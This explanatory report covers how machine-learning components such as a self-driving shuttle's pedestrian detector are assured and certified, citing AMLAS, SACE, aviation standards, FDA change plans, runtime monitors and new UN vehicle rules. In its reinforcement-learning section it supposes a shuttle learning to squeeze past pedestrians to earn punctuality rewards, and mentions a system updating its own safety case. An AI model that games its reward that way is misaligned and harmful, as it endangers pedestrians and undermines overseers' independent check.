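The detector is a *neural network*, a long calculation that turns the numbers in a camera image into a list of objects and their positions. Programmers chose the form of the calculation, but not the millions of numbers inside it, called *weights*. In *supervised learning*, people label example images, and a computer adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on them. The network is meant to be right about new images too. A single high-definition picture contains over six million values, so the examples can include only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

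### Requirements and correctness

A requirement for the shuttle's doors can state exactly when they may open. A similar requirement for the detector would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and if anyone could do that, there would be little need for learning. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the *semantic gap*. One of its causes is the transfer of decisions from people to machines, because bus drivers know without being told that someone in a carnival costume is still a person.

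The labelled examples replace the missing definition, so the maker must show that the examples represent the town's streets and that the labels express what people want. Engineers can check this for the situations they think of, but they can't prove it for the ones they don't.

The second premise fails because the requirements for a learned component are usually rates. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car's detector that must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the pictures taken within 80 metres of it. A car could meet this requirement and still drive past a stop sign, with no part broken. DO-178C relies on requirements that already cover safety, but this one permits dangerous errors.

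Under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for such hazards, engineers search for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, that expose a weakness, and then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They must also argue that the conditions they haven't found are unlikely enough to cause harm. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard includes no method for setting a numerical limit on that likelihood.

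### Tracing and covering the code

Reviewers of conventional aviation software can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can point to the weights in a neural network that recognise a child. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what EASA's guidance requires instead. Developers must record how each version of the network was produced, from the raw data through the labelling to the training run. They must also give some explanation of its outputs, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

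The records can help engineers find a bad batch of labels after a failure, but they don't rule out that the network has learned something unwanted. A heat map centred on a pedestrian's legs is reassuring only if it reflects how the network works and would look similar for the next pedestrian. EASA expects additional safety measures where developers can't fully explain the network.

For a neural network, code coverage no longer shows how thorough the testing was. The shuttle's door software needed four well-chosen tests at Level A. In a neural network every image exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. Developers therefore try to cover the operating conditions instead. Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden, each in three or four degrees, which gives 1,728 combinations.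 Even if developers tested all of them, they would still have to assume that the list contains everything that matters, and it omits, for instance, a stop sign reflected in a shop window.

### Small changes in the image

If a shuttle stops in time from 29 km/h and from 31 km/h, testers assume that it will also stop in time from 30 km/h. Conventional software can break this assumption too, but testers can read the code to find the thresholds at which its behaviour changes. A neural network may give a different answer when an image changes in a way that a person would hardly notice, and researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*.

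The substitute is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size alters the result for a given image. Engineers can write a formula that adds increasing amounts of fog to an image, and find the level at which the detector stops meeting its requirement. If that level is thicker than any fog on the route, they can argue that the detector is robust. However, the proof covers only the original images and the fog that the formula describes, while real fog also scatters light from headlamps. Paterson and colleagues add that the proof methods can't yet handle many networks of the size that industry uses.

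### The person who takes over

Aviation has so far mostly kept the sixth premise for learned software. Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the two organizations assigned the function to the undemanding Level D.

The shuttles have no driver, so they must detect when they can't continue and then do something safe. Their ability to detect this is unproved. In sea fog, a detector trained without pictures of it may report that the street is empty with the same confidence as on a clear day. Burton and McDermid use the term *ontological uncertainty* for complete ignorance of something relevant, and argue that only measures outside the system can resolve it.

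### An argument for one trained component

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to connect these substitutes in a safety case. Each of its six stages produces one part of the argument.

| Stage | What the argument must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it, in a defined setting | Descriptions of the system, the setting and the component's task |
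| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks of the data, and a log of how people gathered them |
| 4. Learning | The type of network, its settings and the way it was trained suit the targets | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The network meets the targets on data that its developers never used | Independent tests, and proofs where possible |
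| 6. Deployment | It still meets them on the real hardware, and somebody will notice if an assumption stops being true | Tests of the installed component, and plans for monitoring |

The developers work through the stages during the project and return to earlier ones when a later one reveals a problem. If the detector fails in fog at stage 5, they may have to tighten the requirements and collect more foggy pictures.

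The York stop-sign example shows how many assumptions this can add. The car will drive in Britain, but the pictures come from Germany, so the developers must remove the irrelevant signs. They have too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones, which help only if artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does. The car's computer needs a lighter network with less precise weights, so they must repeat the tests on that computer. Under AMLAS these assumptions remain, but each has a place in the argument where a reviewer can find it.

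Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to define precise safety targets for a network and how to justify the data requirements. The method relies heavily on these two steps because they connect the hazard to the test.

### From a hazard to a remaining doubt

The shuttle's detector can illustrate the whole sequence. All the figures here are invented. The hazard is that the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Suppose the maker allows this to cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the European Union's indicative figure for all causes. Each shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian about once in ten hours, and one in ten of the people it hit would die. The share of pedestrians it may fail to react to is then

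10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. That is a lot to ask of a learned detector, so the maker adds a simple emergency brake that uses a laser sensor and stops for any solid object. If the brake fails for only one in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom the detector misses, the detector may miss one in 1,000.

The engineers now need a target for the network. The detector should recognise pedestrians from 20 metres away, and the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it covers the other 10 metres in 1.2 seconds, enough time for the camera to take 12 pictures at ten per second. The shuttle brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three of them. Suppose the target is to find pedestrians in 90 percent of pictures. If misses were independent from one picture to the next, the shuttle would fail to react to about one pedestrian in 180 million, which looks more than safe enough.

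But someone in a dark coat beside a broken street lamp looks much the same in all 12 pictures. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 in every picture, and always finds the others, scores 95 percent. It passes, although it misses 50 times as many pedestrians as the maker can allow. The target must therefore be based on the share of pedestrians missed rather than the share of pictures.

The engineers require data recorded by the shuttle's own cameras on streets like those on the route. Labellers must also mark pedestrians who are partly hidden. The recordings must include enough children, wheelchair users and people who have fallen over. They must also cover all 648 combinations of three levels each of light, rain and concealment, two levels each of mist and glare, and six kinds of pedestrian. The 40,000 test scenes, each a short recording of one pedestrian, provide about 62 for each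 combination.

The detector has met its target. It recognises the pedestrian in 39,990 of 40,000 scenes, missing one in 4,000. Allowing for chance, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 2,400 in similar scenes.

Now suppose that seven of the ten missed pedestrians were children half hidden by a parked van at dusk in dry weather. The detector missed 11 percent of such children in the test. If they make up 1 percent of the pedestrians the shuttles meet, the detector will miss about one pedestrian in 830 on the route, which is too many. The test report is accurate, but the test had a different mix of scenes from the street.

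The maker can collect more pictures of half-hidden children and train the detector again. For the other combinations, 62 scenes without a miss would still show only that the detector misses fewer than about one pedestrian in 20. The emergency brake's figure of one in 1,000 has even less support. To show it by testing, the engineers would need about 3,000 pedestrians whom the detector had missed, which would take 12 million scenes at one miss in 4,000. They could argue instead that a laser doesn't depend on daylight or the colour of a coat. That is a good argument for the person by the broken lamp, but not for a child behind a van, because the van blocks the laser as well as the camera.

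Burton and McDermid's three kinds of uncertainty help show what the maker can do about these doubts. *Specification uncertainty* is about what the system should do and where, including whether the 648 combinations are the right ones. *Technical uncertainty* is about how the detector will perform, including on inputs unlike its training examples. *Assurance uncertainty* is about whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion. More test scenes of the same kinds would reduce assurance uncertainty, but they can't reveal a condition missing from the list.

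### Weighting errors by how often they occur

Dong and colleagues' method for learned classifiers could have exposed the problem with the mix of scenes, because it weights errors by how often each kind of input occurs in use. They first tried it on a simple task, labelling points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each so small that all the points in it should have the same correct label. They estimated each cell's frequency from the density of the existing data, and its error rate by testing the classifier on random points from the cell. The ordinary test error was 1.8 percent, but the method's estimate was 0.49 percent. An unweighted average over the cells was even lower, 0.30 percent, because the errors clustered near the boundary between the two classes, where points were also most common.

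The method is much harder to apply to images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers before estimating frequencies, and checked only a sample of regions. Checking one region took 0.43 seconds for pictures of handwritten digits and 6.74 seconds for small colour photographs. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs.

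Some of the results disagreed with ordinary test scores. Training the photograph classifier to resist small disturbances raised its test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent, but the method rated it as more reliable. The same kind of training cut the traffic-sign robot's accuracy score from 0.98 to 0.81, and the results suggested that it could make the robot less reliable. A maker who looked only at test scores, or only at robustness, could choose the less reliable network.

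The method needs seven assumptions, including that the data represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. The most doubtful one is that the classifier's majority answer is correct in cells with no labelled data. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption where a classifier has regions of very poor performance, and suggest paying people to label more points. They doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. The very narrow margin of error on the 0.49 percent estimate doesn't account for the chance that an assumption is false.

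### An argument for the whole shuttle

A perfect pedestrian detector would not make the shuttle safe if the shuttle stopped in the wrong place. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the York researchers' companion method for the complete vehicle. Its eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification.

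The top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, divides into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. This division makes the maker address the absence of a driver explicitly. If thick fog comes in while a shuttle is halfway along its route, the maker has to show that the shuttle recognises the fog, possibly using cameras the fog has obscured, switches safely to another way of operating, and keeps the risk low afterwards. Stopping at once may be a poor choice outside the fire station, where the shuttle could block fire engines.

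SACE assumes that someone has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". It also addresses single autonomous systems, without explicitly considering several working together. This could leave a gap for the shuttles, because all 50 might stop in the same fog and block ambulances on the town's main road.

### Learning from rewards

Supervised learning has a correct answer for every example, but in *reinforcement learning* a program tries out actions and receives a reward or a penalty for the results. If a shuttle learned to drive with a reward for punctuality and a penalty for hard braking, it might learn to squeeze past pedestrians instead of stopping for them. This behaviour would fit the rewards, so the mistake would be in the choice of rewards.

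In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) propose a safety argument for systems that keep changing their behaviour. At every moment, the system must be in a safe configuration, changing safely to another one, moving safely to a *fail-safe* state with reduced functions, or already in that state. They leave the evidence for this argument to later work.

Gathering that evidence requires trade-offs. Strict limits on what a system may try make it easier to analyse, but they may also prevent it from discovering the safest behaviour. Simulation lets the system make mistakes without hurting anyone, but what it learns there may not suit the real world. Bragg and Habli also ask whether a system that has moved beyond its designers' understanding should update its own safety case, an idea they call "highly contentious". An authority would then lose the independent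 check that a safety case is meant to allow, because the same system would produce both the behaviour and the argument that the behaviour is safe.

Doctors and engineers have applied AMLAS to one such system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a major challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment before anyone could write a requirement for the program.

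### The standards in late 2026

Aviation has recognised the problem for years. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out what a new standard would have to provide. It is a statement of concerns from a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards organisation. The committee then began work on the standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

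The draft adds a development cycle for data and training to the existing processes for aircraft systems and software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition covers only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It therefore leaves out functions whose failure could kill people, such as an airborne equivalent of a pedestrian detector. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, set a target of June 2027 for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

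EASA has set the same limit. At first, it will accept only supervised learning that takes place before the aircraft enters service, and no learned components at Levels A or B. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the first set of specifications as a proposal, along with a third issue of its machine-learning guidance. In the meantime, it can set special conditions for individual projects.

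The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules, which is how it came to assess the altitude adviser. This gives it practical experience, but mostly with functions whose failure would matter little. A method that works for those functions may not be strict enough for one at Level A.

In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. Car makers therefore have more guidance to follow than aircraft makers, but they must still justify their own figures for how often a detector may miss a pedestrian.

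### Where the evidence is still about the process

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses more on how developers work than on the network they deliver. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the completeness of the data and for the network's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to small changes, and then to show that the installed system meets them.

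AMLAS contains evidence about both the product and how it was developed. Tests on unseen scenes, proofs of robustness and tests on the vehicle's own computer all measure the product. The claim that the developers chose a suitable type of network and trained it properly depends on their log. Confidence in the labels depends largely on the training of the people who made them, because staff check only a random sample. Confidence in the lists of hazards and conditions depends on who drew them up and how thoroughly they searched. No test of the finished detector could replace this evidence about development, since the tests use the same labels and list of conditions.

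The FAA's approach suits the altitude adviser better than it would the shuttle. The adviser's network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like and compare it with the network's. No algorithm gives the right answer for a street scene, so people have to label each one. The town's authority could still rely less on the maker's process if it recorded its own scenes on the route, had its own staff label them, and kept them from the maker until the test.

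## How approval is tied to a context and kept valid as systems change

Street scenes that the authority records on the shuttles' route can support an approval limited to that route and to the software that passed the test. They are much weaker evidence if the maker moves the shuttles to another town or updates the detector, or if the town rebuilds the streets.

### What an approval covers

An approval always applies to a context. For a medical device, this is mainly the *intended use*, so a company whose software is approved to help doctors assess skin lesions can't sell it to patients under the same approval. An aircraft has operating limits, such as a maximum speed and altitude. An automated vehicle has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. In each case, engineers narrow the context so that they have to argue for the system's safety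 in fewer situations.

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. Its makers might restrict it to fair weather and a few downtown streets with similar-looking pavements. People would supervise the robot, and it would also check its surroundings. Such limits can make a system much less useful, and a good deal of uncertainty may remain even within them.

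The invented shuttles show how much a safety argument can depend on its context. Suppose their maker first won approval for a business park with no school nearby. In the earlier test, the detector missed 11 percent of children half hidden by a parked van at dusk, and almost nobody else. If such children make up one in 10,000 pedestrians at the business park, the detector misses about one pedestrian in 11,600 there and easily meets its target of no more than one in 1,000. On the town's route, where such children make up one in 100 pedestrians, the same detector misses one in 830 and fails.

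The shuttle and the test results are the same in the town as in the business park. If the first safety case claimed only that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a reader could copy it for the town without seeing that the claim might not hold there. The school crossing also has hazards that the business park did not, such as a crossing warden who steps into the road with a sign. The maker could keep the shuttles away from the school on winter afternoons, but many families would want the bus then.

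### Why nobody can list an open environment in full

Certification usually assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance and that the set will not change during the system's life. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that this may not be true of complex autonomous systems. An operational design domain (ODD) describes streets by the features somebody thought to name. Engineers can keep adding features, but they can't know when the list is complete.

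The streets also change. In Diemert and Weber's example, city officials who may not know about the robot have some kerbs painted bright red to stop cars from parking, and the robot may no longer recognise the edge of the pavement.

Roadworks cause similar trouble for real vehicles. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Roadworks are well known and easy to list, but it is hard to show that the vehicle will recognise each new arrangement of cones and signs.

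### Approving each significant change

Regulators have traditionally dealt with change by approving the product again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, generally requires a new application if a change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The EU's AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification".

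Having an outsider reassess every important change keeps a check on those changes, but it can discourage improvements. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that the cost of reassessment in Europe often leads makers to sell devices with a fixed AI model. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

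The maker is usually the first to decide which changes are significant, and Boeing's expansion of MCAS shows how dangerous that can be. The decision is especially difficult with a neural network, because retraining can alter millions of weights at once. A shuttle detector retrained on half-hidden children might get worse at recognising wheelchair users, and the maker would not know without repeating the tests for both.

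*Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) reviewed standards for automated driving issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022. Only seven provided for updates to a certified system without repeating the whole certification process. The others left it unclear whether a certificate would remain valid even after an update that taught a car to recognise a new traffic sign.

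In the United States, car makers can sell cars without prior approval, and NHTSA examines a fix after the maker has released it. In October 2025 the agency began investigating Waymo after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate.

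Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA's query isn't a finding against the company, and the count doesn't adjust for how far the cars drove before and after the update, so the fix may have helped without being enough.

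### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device, so the maker can introduce them without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The FDA's current version, dated August 2025, has the same three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol has four components. The table shows what a similar plan might contain for the shuttle's detector, although the FDA does not regulate shuttles.

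| Part of the plan | What the maker must explain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the detector to miss fewer half-hidden children |
| Protocol: data | How it will collect data and keep test data separate | New scenes from the route, with some locked away for testing |
| Protocol: retraining | What will change and what triggers retraining | Adjust the weights after every 5,000 new scenes |
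| Protocol: evaluation | Which tests and pass marks apply | Fewer misses among these children, and no more among other pedestrians |
| Protocol: updates | How it will install the change, tell users and monitor the results | Start with two shuttles and keep the old version ready |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Check whether more cautious detection causes more hard braking |

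The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker must record the failure and leave that change out. Departing from the plan generally makes the device unlawful to sell. The FDA will also consider changes that software makes automatically or that differ from one hospital to another, but it advises makers to discuss automatic updates with it first and set clear boundaries for them.

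A plan also has to prevent slow decline. If each new version could be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last, the device could be 20 points less sensitive after ten updates, even though every update had passed. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each version with the original device as well as with the previous version. It also asks how makers will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

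The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. In one example, the maker of a hospital patient monitor retrains its software to reduce false alarms, as planned, and finds that the retrained version can now predict when a patient will become unstable. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of a ventilator program makes the change it planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

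IMVARIA used a change control plan to update Fibresolve, its software for analysing chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The original version used only the scan, and the new one also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by IMVARIA staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, while the original identified 34. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6 percent.

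The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by ten percentage points or more, and the new version passed. The differences were too small to show that it was better. The 300 patients were the same ones used in the study behind the original approval. Reusing them allowed a close comparison but did not show how the software performs on patients hospitals have seen since.

These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 such devices the agency authorised in 2024. In Europe, the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The European Commission proposed similar plans for medical devices in December 2025. Freyer and colleagues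 welcome them but point out that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee the changes they will need.

A change control plan relies on the warrant that any new version passing the plan's tests will be safe enough. The authority has to accept this warrant before those versions are built. That is reasonable for a skin-lesion program that will run on two more smartphones with similar cameras. It is less reasonable for a shuttle detector with a new kind of neural network, because the old tests may miss the new network's weaknesses.

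### Widening an approval in stages

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose making revision a normal part of approval. Under *dynamic certification*, an authority approves specific uses in specific contexts and revises these approvals as evidence arrives. The shuttles might first carry passengers in the business park by day, then in the town, and only later past the school.

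The engineers begin by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each, and the variations it should withstand. They can revise any of these descriptions as they learn more. Testing has three stages, and a project can return to an earlier one:

- *Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. Engineers check that the modules work together and build models of the system and its surroundings.
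- *Transitional testing* puts the system in real but controlled surroundings, such as an industrial park with little traffic. The engineers deliberately create hard situations to find out where it fails.
- *Confirmatory testing* is closely monitored operation within the approved uses and contexts. It can also reveal that the system works as designed but that its designers misunderstood what people wanted.

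*Formal models*, mathematical descriptions precise enough for software to analyse, connect these stages. In the paper's example, a delivery drone that loses radio contact must land wherever it is, possibly on a delivery robot. The model divides the area into squares and includes the probability p₁ that the drone loses contact and lands, and the probability p₂ that a grounded drone regains contact. Software then finds the flying strategy most likely to deliver the parcel without hitting the robot.

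If the designers assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone succeeds at least about 93 percent of the time. If tests then show that the two differ, the designers must recalculate with separate values. They might allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb may meet that limit while a city centre, where concrete buildings block the signal, doesn't. The designers could then fit a better radio or add transmitters. In another version of the city, the drone can land on rooftops and has a strategy that succeeds whatever the two probabilities are. It may have to wait a long time for the robot to move, though.

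This model is far simpler than a real city, so its 93 percent isn't a reliable forecast. It is more useful for showing which facts about a place matter to the approval. The shuttle's detector meets its target as long as half-hidden children at dusk make up less than about 0.8 percent of pedestrians. An authority could make that limit a condition of approval and have someone count pedestrians on each proposed route.

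Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal with drug approval. The FDA first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, and widens the approval as studies and monitoring show that the drug is safe and effective. They call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, though they accept that the procedures would have to differ. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's chemical formula stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas engineers may change a shuttle's software after every stage. Pedestrians near a shuttle also haven't agreed to take part in its testing, as people in a drug trial have.

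A cautious first stage provides evidence slowly. If five shuttles each brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, together they will have about 1,500 of these encounters a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which would take two years. Fifty shuttles would need about ten weeks but would expose ten times as many people to risk at once. In either case, encounters in the business park provide little evidence about how well the detector works on children outside the school.

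### Monitors that keep a system inside its limits

Approval for a context protects people only if the system stays in that context. A *runtime monitor* is separate software that compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing. If the two differ, the monitor might record the difference, alert an operator or stop the vehicle.

Fisher and colleagues use such monitors for *self-certification*, in which a running system checks whether it is still within the limits of its approval but doesn't approve itself again. The system has a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a *self model*, which describes its parts and what they should be able to do. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the system can flag it as faulty. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect.

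In their example, a drone must send its status to the operator at least once a second. When its antenna breaks, the drone updates its self model, and a monitor detects that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. If the drone then finds that it can still send messages and has lost only the ability to receive them, it can continue. Otherwise it tries another way to send its status or makes an emergency landing. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting the requirements automatically from a long, informal safety case would be extremely complex.

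Diemert and Weber show how a monitor can simplify the safety argument for a system that adapts. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controls and becomes dangerous if the water stays above 90°C for more than two seconds. A separate monitor measures the temperature, then closes a valve and cuts the power in time to prevent this, so the maker doesn't have to prove that every adjustment is safe. Without such a monitor, the maker has to show more in the safety case, depending on how the system adapts.

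| Type of adaptation | Shuttle example | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: does not affect safety | Changing the volume of announcements | The adaptation can't interfere with safety functions |
| I: uses settings that are safe throughout the ODD | Choosing between two tested braking settings | The shuttle uses only those settings and switches between them safely |
| II: uses settings that are safe only in narrower conditions | Using a setting tested only on dry roads | As for type I, and the road really is dry, with a safe response if it rains |
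| III: creates new settings during operation | Retraining the detector overnight | The shuttle's own checks are adequate despite their limits, and it responds to signs of danger |

The maker must also support the claims that the monitor checks for the right condition, detects it in time, works when the main system fails, and responds safely. A fog monitor that uses the same camera as the shuttle's detector could fail along with it, so a separate visibility sensor beside the road would be better. False alarms matter too. If the monitor wrongly stopped each shuttle once every 100 hours, the full fleet of 50, which runs 150,000 hours a year, would make 1,500 unnecessary stops in that time, some of them with passengers standing.

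Monitors are often easier to verify than the whole system because they are simpler. This is a good reason to use one for water temperature or vehicle speed, but a much weaker one when the monitor has to recognise a child behind a van, because it then needs much the same abilities as the detector it checks.

### Objections and replies

Staged approval exposes the first users to a system that its makers are still learning about. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that regulation may at first fail to prevent catastrophic losses. They also call "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures, and want developers to predict and test far more before anyone uses the system.

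Supporters can reply that conventional approvals also expose early users to risk, often in greater numbers. That is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't justify skipping tests the maker could have done on a track, and it doesn't address consent. The authority could at least tell residents which stage the shuttles have reached, and require an attendant on board who can brake during the first months.

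Another objection is that monitoring finds only what its designers built it to find. A monitor that measures the distance to obstacles would not flag a car that passes a stopped school bus with plenty of room. The reply is that people should keep looking for failures nobody expected. Transitional testing is meant to do this, and the authority can also collect complaints from bus drivers and parents and have its staff watch a random sample of ordinary journeys. UN vehicle rules also require reports from vehicles in service, but these help only if somebody recognises an event as worth reporting. Such measures reduce the problem, but some failures will still be discovered only after an accident.

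Withdrawing an approval is also harder than refusing one. Before approval, the maker has to show that the shuttles are safe, but afterwards the authority usually has to show that something is wrong. By then the town may have sold its old buses and dismissed the drivers. The 2024 paper argues that a dynamic approval can shrink as well as grow, so an authority could close the school section without stopping the whole service. A maker can also return to an earlier version of the software, a step the FDA invites makers to plan for in its guidance.

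These options are useful only if the authority is willing to act, and everyone who relies on the service will press it not to. An expiry date would help, because the maker would still have to justify the service. Approval for the section past the school could lapse after six months unless the maker produced the agreed evidence. The town would need to keep a few ordinary buses and drivers, because otherwise the authority might feel obliged to renew the approval however poor the evidence was.

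## How self-driving vehicles are approved with a safety case

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles with an *automated driving system* (ADS), which does all of the driving while it is switched on. The date comes from Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must now submit a safety case, which sets out an argument that vehicle approvals usually left implicit. They must also keep monitoring their vehicles after approval, as supporters of staged approval recommend.

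The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but Canada, China, Japan and the United States also take part. It adopted two documents because its members approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where makers certify their own vehicles. The global regulation has no effect in a country until that country puts it into national law. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it can't put the regulation into law must explain why in writing.

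Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it would apply to the invented shuttles. A separate guidance document will explain how to meet the requirements. The draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), adds no obligations. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final.

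### What the maker must show

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the maker's management of safety, its safety case, and its reports from vehicles in service. The table adds test credibility and data recording, which the rules also require, and applies all five requirements to the shuttles.

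| Part | What the maker must provide | A question for the shuttles' authority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life | Can an engineer with doubts delay a release? |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | Does the argument cover the child between the parked vans? |
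| Test credibility | Reasons to trust the simulations, track tests and road tests | Does the simulated shuttle brake on a wet road as the real one does? |
| Monitoring and reporting | Continuing evidence of how the vehicles perform in service | Would the reports show that near misses were increasing? |
| Data recording | Storage on the vehicle for data relevant to safety | Could investigators reconstruct the last seconds before a crash? |

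The driving must also meet requirements. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, explains that the ADS must respond appropriately to normal, critical and failure situations, obey traffic rules and avoid collisions. Nearly all of these terms need interpretation. For example, the appropriate response to fog depends on where the shuttle is when the fog comes in.

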